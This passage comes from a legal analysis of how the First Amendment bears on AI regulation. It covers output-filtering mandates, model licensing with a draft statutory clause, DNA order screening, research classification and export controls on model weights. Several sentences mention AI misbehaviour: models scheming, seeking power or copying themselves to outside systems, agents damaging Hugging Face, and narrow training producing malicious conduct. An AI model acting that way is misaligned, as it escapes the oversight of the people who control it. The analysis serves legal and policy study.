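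Salib's argument for weaker tests has a more serious problem. Courts are lenient about limits on loudspeakers because a volume limit applies whatever the message is. A law that barred people from discussing pathogens over loudspeakers would be content-based, even though a loudspeaker is only a tool. Similarly, the postal law in *Lamont* applied only to communist propaganda, and the Supreme Court struck it down even though the senders were foreign. A court could therefore accept that a model's answers are nobody's speech and still apply strict scrutiny to a filter that targets one subject.

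Barthold argues for full First Amendment protection. He treats the choice of training data and safeguards as editing, and compares developers to the organisers of a Boston parade. The Supreme Court held in 1995 that the organisers had a First Amendment right to exclude a group, even though they had let almost everyone else march. In his view, a human choice anywhere in the process is enough for protection. But Volokh and his co-authors worry that this kind of reasoning would protect too much, since hiring and budget decisions also affect what a company says, and the First Amendment presumably does not protect all of them.

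Barthold has a better argument: if answers had no protection, a government could require every chatbot to say that an election was stolen. Salib's partial protection would prevent this only if courts enforced it firmly against viewpoint-based rules.

The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024) also argues for strict scrutiny in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, but for laws on creating and distributing language models rather than laws on their answers. He leaves the status of answers open, but thinks that laws against generating instructions for making illegal drugs or arranging a murder "would have doctrinal support". His distinction affects how a mandate should be drafted, because refusal training changes the model and a classifier does not. If he is right, a mandate is legally safer when it lets the developer choose the method.

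### What *Moody v. NetChoice* leaves open

*Moody* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media platforms could remove or rank posts. A majority of the Supreme Court explained that compiling other people's posts into a feed according to a platform's own standards is expressive activity. But the Court sent both cases back, without striking down either law, because the lower courts had not properly considered everything the laws covered. As Barthold acknowledges, the explanation about feeds was not necessary to that result, although the Court meant it to guide the lower courts.

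The majority also said it was not dealing with feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, argues on this basis that chatbots may get weaker protection, since they mainly respond to prompts. In a concurrence, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked, but did not answer, whether a human being has made an expressive choice if a company leaves a language model to decide which posts are hateful.

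Chatbots do not fit neatly on either side of this line, because their answers depend on the prompt but also follow the developer's standards about what to refuse. Those standards are the closest equivalent to the moderation in *Moody*, so a developer's claim is strongest when the government tries to stop it from refusing requests. A developer whose policy already forbids help with biological weapons could hardly say that a ban on such help suppresses its message. A company that advertised an uncensored model would have a better case, and users could still assert their own right to read the answers.

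### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

A 14-year-old boy, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's developer, which asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies* on First Amendment grounds. She accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but drew on Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output is speech. She had not yet heard evidence, and she did not hold that the output is unprotected. The case later settled, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. Lawyers for a state can cite *Garcia* to show that the question is open, but the ruling does not bind any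 other court.

### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205 mainly regulated decisions rather than conversation. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026. According to Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, xAI made a speech claim about its editorial decisions and also argued that the law was too vague, regulated business outside Colorado and violated equal protection.

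xAI's speech claim was weak where the law covered hiring or lending, because rejecting an applicant is an act even if a language model recommends it. Barthold, who wants full protection for a model's answers, agrees that the government may ban using a model to discriminate by race in hiring. xAI had a stronger argument that the law's exemption for uses that increase diversity favored one viewpoint.

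No court had ruled on these arguments before the law changed. The US Justice Department joined the suit on xAI's side, and on 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement at the request of xAI and the state (Colorado Politics, *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes it as imposing transparency and documentation duties, and giving consumers rights, when automated tools materially influence important decisions. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delays it.

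EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* noted that the new law drops many of the provisions xAI had challenged, so the court may have nothing left to decide on some or all of xAI's claims. Gibson's *xAI v. Weiser* (2026) reported that the case was still open on 1 June. Under the agreed pause, xAI can seek an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules, including rules under the replacement law.

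### One ban under each theory

A legislature worried about biological weapons might write:

> A developer shall take reasonable measures to prevent a covered model from giving step-by-step help with making or spreading a biological agent that could cause mass casualties.

The table shows how a court might treat this ban under each theory.

| Theory | Test for the ban | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
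| Answers are the developer's speech (Barthold) | Strict scrutiny | Uncertain: the interest is compelling, but the state must show that narrower measures would not work |
| Readers have a right to the answers (Volokh and colleagues) | Probably strict scrutiny | Uncertain for the same reason, even if the developer has no wish to give the answers |
| Users speak through the model (Volokh and colleagues) | Probably strict scrutiny when the ban hinders a user's own writing | A novelist or scientist might win an exception, but the ban could stand for others |
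| Answers are nobody's speech (Salib) | Intermediate scrutiny or weaker | Probably valid, with some room for a safety margin |
| Models are speech, but the status of answers is open (Paradis) | Strict scrutiny if the law dictates how to train the model; otherwise unsettled | Better for the state if developers may use a classifier instead |
| Speech that is unprotected from a person is unprotected from AI (Sunstein) | Rational-basis review for help that amounts to a crime | Valid, but only for that part of the ban |

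Until the Supreme Court chooses among these theories, a drafter should prepare for strict scrutiny. Exempting public information would help a rule survive, because a state gains little by hiding what anyone can find in a library. But the exemption would let a model collect scattered public methods and explain why an experiment failed, which may be the help an attacker needs most.

### When an answer is part of a crime

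Sunstein argues that criminal solicitation, extortion and fraudulent advertising remain unprotected when a machine writes the words. The exception for speech integral to crime, which *Giboney* established, also applies to machine-written words. But he warns that a law banning all "unprotected" AI output might be too vague, because the law on what counts as unprotected is so complicated, so a statute should name the crime it covers.

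Federal law offers a template. Since 1999 it has been a crime to teach someone how to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the lesson to be used for a federal crime of violence, or knows that the student plans to use it for one. This offence would cover a person who deliberately used a chatbot to train a terrorist, but rarely the chatbot's developer, which seldom knows what its users intend.

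A legislature could require a developer to close a user's account once it learns that the user is planning an attack. A court would probably uphold this duty under the exception if it required actual knowledge of a specific plan. But the duty would not stop the first dangerous answer, and a developer could avoid it by not looking for warning signs.

### Screening DNA orders

Salib considers every alternative to regulating outputs second-best, because bad actors will be harder to control as capable models spread. For biological weapons, though, an attacker needs materials as well as instructions. In 2018 Canadian researchers described how they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA fragments they had bought from a commercial supplier. A legislature can regulate that purchase without touching anyone's conversation:

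> A seller of synthetic DNA must check each order against a federal list of dangerous sequences. If an order matches, the seller must confirm the customer's identity and lawful purpose before shipping it. A manufacturer of machines that make DNA must build the same check into each machine.

A rule on DNA sales covers the molecule the seller ships, and the customer may still read, publish or discuss the sequence of letters that describes it. A court would therefore probably apply rational-basis review. The rule would also work whether an attacker learned the method from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

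Many large suppliers of synthetic DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but an attacker can look for one that does not. A legal duty to screen would still miss foreign sellers, older machines and orders split among several companies. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft also reported that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software failed to recognise them. After an update, the software still missed about 3% of the designs most likely to work.

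Screening would not stop an attack that used a pathogen taken from nature, a poison extracted from plants or a chemical weapon. There is also no equivalent checkpoint for cyberattacks, where the model's output may itself be the weapon.

### Checking who gets access

The identity checks discussed earlier for customers who want to retrain a model or connect it to laboratory equipment could also replace part of an output ban. A legislature could add background checks, which federal rules already require for people who handle the most dangerous pathogens. A court would probably treat these checks as regulating conduct, because they depend on the service the customer buys.

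A requirement to verify anyone who asks about pathogens would be content-based, but it would burden speech less than a ban because verified researchers could still get answers.

Access checks miss people who use stolen accounts or run open-weight models on their own computers. They also miss insiders. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army laboratory, who would have passed most checks.

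### Holding developers to their own policies

A legislature can also require a developer to write and follow a policy on dangerous uses, as Illinois does with safety frameworks. Here too, the state should penalize the developer only for breaking promises about process, such as a promise to run a classifier on every conversation or to test it each month.

This approach covers ordinary chat accounts, which DNA screening and access checks do not. It also lets the developer decide which questions are dangerous and which are legitimate. But a developer could comply fully by running a weak classifier every day, and one that promised no classifier would have nothing to comply with. If the legislature sets a minimum standard for what the classifier must block, the duty becomes an output-filtering mandate again.

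These substitutes can also make an output ban harder to defend. Under strict scrutiny, a challenger will argue that the state could have screened DNA orders instead of restricting what people read. The state can answer that an alternative counts only if it would be about as effective. A legislature that wants both measures should therefore collect evidence of the attacks that screening would miss, and limit the ban to outputs that would help with those attacks.

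## Requiring approval before release or banning publication

A licensing law lets a government agency decide whether the public gets a model at all, whereas an output filter controls the model's answers one at a time. Licensing resembles the old English control of printing more closely than most other AI measures do, and a ban on publishing AI research resembles it even more.

### How a licence would work

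Suppose a developer has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and wants to sell access to it. Under a typical licensing scheme, it would go through four steps:

1. Application: the developer describes the model, its safeguards and its own test results.
2. Tests: the agency checks whether the model can, for example, break into networks or help someone make a pathogen.
3. Decision: the agency approves the release, approves it with conditions or refuses.
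4. Appeal: the developer asks a senior official, and then a court, to reverse a refusal.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a licensing body for advanced models in 2023. Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would instead require developers to join a federal testing programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for failing to join. Officials have also delayed a release without a licensing statute. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview at the government's request before officials cleared a broad launch in July 2026.

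A legislature can require approval at four points:

| What needs approval | What a refusal stops | Speech exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model never exists | Moderate: the agency judges no answers, but a refusal works like a cap on computing |
| Offering access | The public cannot use the model through the developer's service | High: users lose every answer, including harmless ones |
| Releasing weights | Outsiders cannot run, study or modify the model | High: the developer wants to publish a file, and courts have not settled whether weights are speech |
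| Publishing research | Readers never learn of a finding | Highest: a research paper is ordinary speech |

Developers often release a model's training code along with its weights. Mark and Scher argue that the First Amendment probably protects training code, even if it does not protect weights, because engineers read and discuss the code. A rule that requires a licence to release weights should therefore leave developers free to publish their training code.

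### Advance bans

In *Near v. Minnesota*, the 1931 nuisance case discussed earlier, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to reverse a Minnesota judge's order barring Jay Near from publishing another "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper. According to the official summary of the decision, the state could not avoid the constitutional guarantee by calling the publication a business and the business a nuisance. The law was unconstitutional even though it let the publisher defend himself by proving truth and good motives.

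The Court allowed for exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States* points out that the Court did not explore what kinds of restriction count as prior restraints. Later courts therefore had to decide which ones do.

In June 1971 the *New York Times* began publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The government asked the courts to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing it. The Supreme Court refused 6–3, 17 days after the first article appeared. Its short unsigned opinion held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Justice Potter Stewart added that he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.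 Mark and Scher treat his words as the test for an advance ban, although only one other justice joined his opinion. It would be hard to show that most AI dangers meet this test, because they are uncertain and depend on what someone later does with a model.

### Permit systems

Courts are more willing to accept a permit system if it protects speakers from delay and bias. Ronald Freedman showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state conceded that it would have licensed the film but convicted him anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the justices reversed the conviction and required three safeguards:

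- The censor must prove that the film is unprotected expression.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant a licence or go to court. Any hold on the film before the judge rules must also be as short as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

The Court reasoned that a censor, whose "business is to censor", may care less about free expression than a judge does. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, but the first ruling on one film had taken four months.

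*Freedman* set no rigid deadlines, but drafters can look to two later cases in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled on specific time limits. In *Teitel Film Corp. v. Cusack* (1968), the Court found that Chicago's film ordinance gave the city too long, 50 to 57 days, before it had to go to court. In *United States v. Thirty-Seven Photographs* (1971), the Court allowed customs officials 14 days to go to court over photographs they had seized as obscene, and gave the trial court another 60 to decide. It thought 74 days was tolerable for importers, who are used to slow shipments, but warned that the limits might differ in other contexts.

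A quick decision can still be arbitrary. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor refuse permits for newspaper boxes on public property with almost no standards. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission has a reason to cover him favourably. If an agency could refuse to approve any model it found "contrary to the public interest", developers would have a similar reason to make their chatbots flatter the government. Under *Freedman* and *Lakewood*, a developer could challenge such a law without first applying for a licence.

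The rules are looser when officials don't consider the content of speech. Chicago required permits for large events in its parks. Officials had 28 days to decide and could refuse on 13 grounds, none of which concerned what anyone would say. Campaigners for legal marijuana sued after the city refused some of their applications. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park Dist.* (2002), a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court held that such a permit system does not need the *Freedman* safeguards, though it still needs adequate standards and effective review by a court.

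### Could a licence for models survive?

Mark and Scher think it could. Their paper came from a project supervised by Scher's technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI. To the clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge mentioned earlier, they add a fourth safeguard, that the government must justify any refusal.

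They argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as scheming or seeking power, so a court might treat an approval requirement as content-neutral and apply *Thomas*. Their example of real censorship is the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which declines to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. But they accept that tests for help with biological weapons will probably be content-based and face strict scrutiny. For those tests, they rely on *Holder*, in which the government did not have to prove that a terrorist group was about to attack.

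The four safeguards would not be enough if models count as speech. Under *Freedman*, a censor can block a film only by proving that it is unprotected, and courts have not recognised dangerous models as an unprotected category. The agency's decisions would still have to pass strict or intermediate scrutiny, however quickly it made them. *Thomas* also concerned a public park, where a city must allocate limited space, whereas releasing a model uses no public property. Since *Chiles*, the government would find it much harder to argue, as Mark and Scher do, that blocking bioweapon instructions is more like banning conduct than speech.

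A licensing law would also face strict scrutiny under Paradis's approach. If Barthold is right that a developer's design choices are editing, an agency that refuses a licence until the developer retrains its model is acting as the model's editor. This objection has some force because retraining a model to pass a safety test could also change what it says on other subjects. In research that Mark and Scher cite, training a model to write insecure code sometimes made it malicious in unrelated conversations.

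Supporters of licensing can reply that approving a product does not restrain speech. The Food and Drug Administration keeps untested drugs off the market, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft design and production. Salib explains that AI systems learn their code rather than receive it from a programmer, and that the code is too complex for any human to interpret. A regulator would therefore have to test a model to learn what it does, as with a drug.

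But people take a drug for its effect on the body, not to learn something from it. In *United States v. Caronia* (2012), a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of a salesman who had promoted an approved drug for unapproved uses. The government could not punish truthful speech about lawful uses of the drug, even though the FDA could control its sale.

The comparison with drugs and aircraft works badly for a model that explains how to grow a pathogen, and best for one that breaks into a hospital's network, because the break-in can hurt patients who never read the model's output. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny to a licence that depended only on what a model does through tools, and strict scrutiny to one that depended on the model's answers.

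Even intermediate scrutiny could be difficult to pass, because refusing to approve a model also blocks harmless uses such as drafting letters and explaining tax forms. An agency could often prevent break-ins by approving the model for conversation and forbidding the developer to connect it to tools. This would not work for open weights, because anyone who downloads them can add the tools.

### A model clause with deadlines

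A legislature that wanted to license models based on their actions could write:

> (a) A developer shall not release a covered model until the agency approves the release or a time limit in this section expires.
>
> (b) The agency may oppose a release only if, in tests where it can use tools, the model breaks into computer systems or copies itself to outside systems at a rate above the limits in force when the developer applied. The agency shall not consider ideas or opinions in the model's output.
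>
> (c) Within 14 days of receiving an application, the agency shall approve the release or ask a court to prohibit it. If it does neither, the developer may release the model.
>
> (d) The court shall decide within 30 days of the agency's request. If it does not, the developer may release the model.
>
> (e) The agency must prove that the model exceeds the limits and that no lesser restriction would adequately protect the public.

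| Element | Safeguard it meets |
|---|---|
| Limits set before the developer applies, and no judging of opinions | Clear standards, as *Lakewood* and *Thomas* require |
| 14 days to approve or sue | A short, fixed period for the agency, as in *Freedman* and *Teitel* |
| No hold beyond 44 days in total | A brief restraint before the court rules |
| 30 days for the court | A prompt judicial decision |
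| Proof by the agency | The burden on the government |

The 44-day maximum is well under the 74 days that the Supreme Court accepted for imports, but 30 days is a short time for a judge to hear technical evidence. The legislature could give the judge 60 days without exceeding 74 in total, but a longer hold does more damage in a market where models go out of date within months.

The clause gives up some safety, because an agency that misses a deadline for lack of staff has to allow the release of a dangerous model. The clause also omits biological weapons. A legislature could cover them in a separate section with the same deadlines, so that a court could strike down that section and leave the rest.

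### Can anyone test a model in 14 days?

An agency with enough computers could run thousands of simulated break-ins in two weeks, but a low score may only show that the testers have not yet found the right prompts or tools. OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The *Financial Times* reported that by April 2025 some testers were getting only days with the company's new models. A study of whether a model helps beginners do laboratory work might take eight weeks, which is longer than the clause's entire time limit.

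The best way to limit delay is to start the review early. In *Freedman*, the Court suggested that exhibitors could submit films far enough ahead for a court to rule before opening night. A developer could give the agency a nearly finished model two months before launch, and the agency would use the final 14 days to check that later training had not made the model more dangerous. But if the law required submission two months ahead, a challenger would ask a court to count those months as part of the delay.

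An agency could also stall by repeatedly calling an application incomplete. The statute should therefore list the required documents and give the agency perhaps two days to ask for anything missing.

Updating the tests could also be slow. Mark and Scher calculate that a federal agency changing a significant rule may need 90 days for White House review of the proposal, 30 to 60 for public comment and 90 for a final review. That makes up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule. Collecting new information from developers needs a separate approval, and the steps they list for it add up to 268 days. They want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. They also think Congress would have to explicitly give the agency licensing power, because courts no longer let agencies infer such major powers from vague statutes.

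A statute could avoid some of the delay by specifying the abilities to test and the pass marks, while letting the agency change individual test tasks without a new rule. Keeping the tasks secret would stop developers from training their models to pass. If a developer disputed a result, a judge could examine the tasks privately.

### Classifying research

Even if an agency can block a dangerous model, someone could still publish the method for building one. Mark and Scher look to the Atomic Energy Act, under which information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", even if a private scientist produced it. Under a similar AI law, a professor who found a much cheaper way to train powerful models might commit a crime by posting it online.

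Mark and Scher expect courts to apply the demanding standard from the Pentagon Papers case and allow a prior restraint only on hard evidence. In 2025, they found no evidence of destruction by AI comparable to the evidence about nuclear bombs. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents can do real damage, but not that publishing a particular paper would cause an immediate disaster. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government persuaded a federal judge to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but that ruling does not bind other courts. A law that punished researchers only after publication would avoid the prior-restraint rules but would still be content-based, so strict scrutiny would probably apply.

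Secrecy would also be difficult to enforce. Anyone with enough chips could use a leaked training method, whereas building a nuclear weapon takes rare materials. Prosecutors sometimes avoid trials over leaks because the evidence might reveal more secrets. Classification could make AI less safe by keeping outside researchers from learning about flaws in developers' safety methods.

Scientists can agree to withhold dangerous findings even when no law requires it. From 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard kept several nuclear results out of journals, including evidence that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made their own measurements and wrongly concluded that graphite would not work. They turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The First Amendment does not restrict such voluntary agreements, but one researcher who refuses to join can defeat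 them by publishing.

### Three lighter designs

Under a registration system, a developer files basic facts about a model and can then release it, so the agency learns about the model beforehand but cannot block it. A court would probably treat this requirement like the factual reports discussed earlier. The law should make registration take effect on filing, because an agency that can delay a certificate can turn registration into licensing.

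Self-certification requires more of the developer. American carmakers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government can later test the cars and order recalls. An AI law could require a developer to certify that it ran specified tests and that the model stayed within the limits for break-ins. If the certificate states only facts, a court would probably apply the lenient test for factual disclosures or, at most, intermediate scrutiny. Requiring the developer to certify that the model is "safe for society" would compel it to state an opinion. A careless or dishonest developer could still release a dangerous model.

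A power to withdraw a model lets officials wait for real evidence of harm, but it does not avoid the doctrine of prior restraint. Near had already published nine issues when Minnesota acted, and the order was unconstitutional because it stopped future ones. A withdrawal law should therefore require the agency to go to court first, with the same emergency exception as a shutdown power. Withdrawal works for a model on the developer's own servers but not for weights that people have downloaded, so the safety argument for prior approval is strongest for open-weight models, whose developers also have the best claim to be publishing something.

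### The European Union's approach

The EU combines versions of all three lighter designs. Under its AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks if a general-purpose model reaches 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The developer must also test the model, reduce what the Act calls systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it does not have to wait for a licence.

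The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall them. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €600 million, far more than the penalties in California or Illinois.

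Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, limits on expression must be set by law, necessary and proportionate, so a European court would weigh an order to withdraw a model against the danger the model poses. The EU AI Act defines systemic risk to include harm to "society as a whole". An American agency that could withdraw models on that ground would face the objection, from *Lakewood*, that its discretion is unlimited. It would also face strict scrutiny if it withdrew a model because of the model's ideas.

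An American legislature could copy the EU's notification and testing duties but allow withdrawals only by court order and only for listed physical and technical dangers. A model could then not be withdrawn because it manipulates public opinion, which the EU's broader definition may allow. The European rules may still affect Americans, because a developer that changes a model to satisfy the Commission may release the same version in the United States. The First Amendment would give the developer no claim against the Commission.

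## Export controls on model weights

An export control requires a licence to send something abroad or share it with a foreigner. Like the release licences in the previous section, export controls on model weights raise the question of whether sending out a file counts as publishing. Courts have considered a version of this question since the 1990s, when the US government controlled encryption software much as it controlled weapons.

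### How an export licence works

Suppose an American developer wants to copy a model's weights to a data centre in Brazil. Under the Commerce Department's export rules, it would work through four questions:

1. Is the item on the control list? Each entry has a code. In 4E091, the entry written for model weights, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology.
2. Does the item need a licence for this destination, recipient and use? Some items need one only for a few countries.
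3. Does an exception apply, for example for close allies?
4. If not, will the department grant a licence? It can approve the export, attach conditions or refuse.

The rules mostly do not apply to published technology and software, meaning anything already available to the public with no limit on passing it on. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download generally needs no licence, but may need one to send the same file privately to a customer in Brazil. The exclusion keeps export officials from censoring scientific journals, and a government can do little to contain a file that is already public, though exempting the wider release seems backwards as security policy.

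If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law also treats this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents do not count as foreign. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, under a similar law on military technology, partly for letting a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with restricted data on drones. Deemed-export rules come closer to regulating conversation than rules on shipping files do, because a person can break them by explaining controlled technology to a colleague.

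### Three cases about code

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused him permission to publish either the program or the paper describing it. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) recounts that a district court held that both were speech. The court also suggested that speech includes object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, as well as source code, the text that programmers write and read.

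In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel also ruled for Bernstein, on narrower grounds. The judges reasoned that cryptographers used source code to explain ideas to each other, much as economists use graphs. They struck down the licence requirement as a prior restraint but expressed no view on object code.

No court has to follow the panel's opinion in *Bernstein*, although judges still cite its reasoning. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges, and the government settled before the rehearing. Many programmers remember the case as having established that "code is speech", but Rozenshtein points out that the panel said much less than that.

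*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. Officials told him he could export a printed book chapter containing the code but would need a licence to export the same code in electronic form. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas about programming. It compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Under *Junger*, courts consider what the code can do only when they decide whether the government has a good enough reason for its rule. The judges chose intermediate scrutiny and sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed.

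In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit ruled for the government's side even though it held that code can be speech. Eric Corley's website had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, in both source and object code. Relying on *Vartuli*, a case about currency-trading software, the court held that a programmer's commands to a computer are never speech. It held that code is speech when it tells another programmer something, and it included object code because a few people can read it. But it upheld an order against posting the program because the law was aimed at the program's ability to unlock DVDs.

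### Files for a plastic pistol

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns with a 3D printer. One set is for the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number, and others are for AR-15 rifle parts. Some of the files are ordinary text, including notes on federal gun laws. The rest include design files, which let a user view and alter a digital model of an object, and manufacturing files, which are ready to print.

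New Jersey's attorney general threatened the company with legal action in July 2018. That November the state made it a crime to give anyone in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part, unless the recipient has a gun maker's licence. The company sued, together with a gun-rights group whose members wanted the files.

On 12 February 2026, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled for the state in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Krause (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that code can be speech, but that courts cannot assume it is. Anyone claiming First Amendment protection must show that the particular use the law burdens communicates ideas. Courts apply no First Amendment test to "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

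Krause told courts to consider five things:

- the code's technical form, such as source code or object code
- how people use it in context
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea or both
- what it communicates, if anything

She did not say which of these matters most or how many a challenger needs.

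She rejected *Junger*'s comparison with music, arguing that playing or writing music is always expressive and that writing a score does not by itself make a machine do anything. Borrowing from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, she added that robbing a bank is a very good way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it. If the capacity to teach were enough for First Amendment protection, she reasoned, every law against spreading computer viruses would need a constitutional defence. She thought the aeronautical charts in *Winter*, which pilots use as tools, were a better comparison.

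The company's complaint failed for two reasons. First, the company did not identify which files New Jersey had banned. The state does not object to a text file about the National Firearms Act, and a file "concerning" the Liberator might be a history of the pistol. Second, the company alleged almost nothing about what the files communicate, except that they express "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter". It did allege that the files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores", but not who reads them or what those people learn.

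The panel therefore never decided whether gun-printing files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law would survive if they were. The company had declined the trial judge's offer to let it add facts. A developer challenging a control on weights should avoid the same mistake by naming the researchers who study its model and describing their findings.

### The petition to the Supreme Court

On 10 August 2026 the company asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Its lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that the Third Circuit put the steps in the wrong order. Incitement and threats also have practical effects, but courts still treat them as speech before asking whether the state may punish them. The lawyers object that a plaintiff now needs something like expert testimony to get past a motion to dismiss. They report that a federal judge in Florida adopted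 Krause's five factors within about two weeks and denied a publisher temporary relief.

The petitioners are right that the Third and Sixth Circuits now disagree, since Judge Krause explicitly rejected *Junger*'s reasoning. Their claim that this is an unusually clean case for resolving the disagreement is less convincing. *Junger* was about source code, and nobody has yet explained to a court what kind of code the gun files are. Half of the petition also concerns the separate question of whether a Texas court should have heard the case, so the justices could take up that question and ignore the one about code.

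The Supreme Court's docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184, shows that New Jersey at first declined to respond. The Court requested a response on 24 September, which usually means at least one justice wanted to hear more, though the Court turns down many petitions after such a request. New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November. As of 2 December, the justices had not decided whether to hear the case.

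### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein gives the fullest argument that model weights are usually not protected expression. A large model's weights are a list of billions of numbers, and even a skilled engineer cannot tell what they mean by reading them. People mostly share them so that a machine can run them. In his view, this makes weights more like object code than source code, and he thinks courts have been wise not to extend protection to object code. *Corley* complicates his argument because it did protect object code, though only as communication between programmers. Mark and Scher reached the same conclusion as Rozenshtein about weights.

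One of three arguments that export controls on model weights restrict speech is that the weights embody the developer's own expression. Barthold and others regard the choice of training data and safeguards as editing. But a car also embodies its designer's choices, and a court that accepted this argument would still have to explain why sending someone a product that embodies design choices is speech.

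Another objection to these controls is that weights carry knowledge to researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla warned the Commerce Department that export controls on publishing weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue", as Rozenshtein reports. He compares weights to the raw output of a seismograph and replies that, even if the law protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to operate a model. That describes most downloads of a commercial model, but it poorly describes a small model that a scientist releases for others to analyze. In 2023 researchers examined the weights of a tiny network trained on a kind of clock arithmetic and found that it turned each number into a rotation around a circle, a method its creators had not programmed.

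The third argument is that people need weights to speak. Rozenshtein partly accepts this. A government could not ban a video game just because its object code is not speech, and he thinks a control on weights might likewise violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. But he argues that most people use models in the cloud and never need the weights. His point is weaker for a journalist who cannot send a source's documents to an AI company and so runs an open-weight model on her own computer.

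The table applies the Sixth and Third Circuits' approaches to four transfers. Extending *Junger* from source code to weights is itself a guess.

| Transfer | Under *Junger* | Under *Defense Distributed* |
|---|---|---|
| Training code posted with a research paper | Speech | Speech, if the author shows that people read it |
| Weights released for researchers to study | Probably speech | Probably speech, with evidence of what researchers learn |
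| Weights released mainly so that businesses can run the model | Probably speech | Probably not speech, though users could assert their own rights |
| Closed weights copied to the developer's own data centre abroad | Arguably speech, but a weak claim | Not speech |

The results differ most for the commercial open release, which is also the most important transfer for safety. Under *Defense Distributed*, the government might need only a rational basis for controlling it. Under *Junger*, the government would have to pass intermediate scrutiny, with evidence of the danger and of how the control reduces it. Requiring a licence to publish would also trigger the permit safeguards from *Freedman*, at least if officials judged the content of the model's output. Even so, *Corley* shows that a rule aimed at what code does can survive.

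### The 2025 control on closed weights

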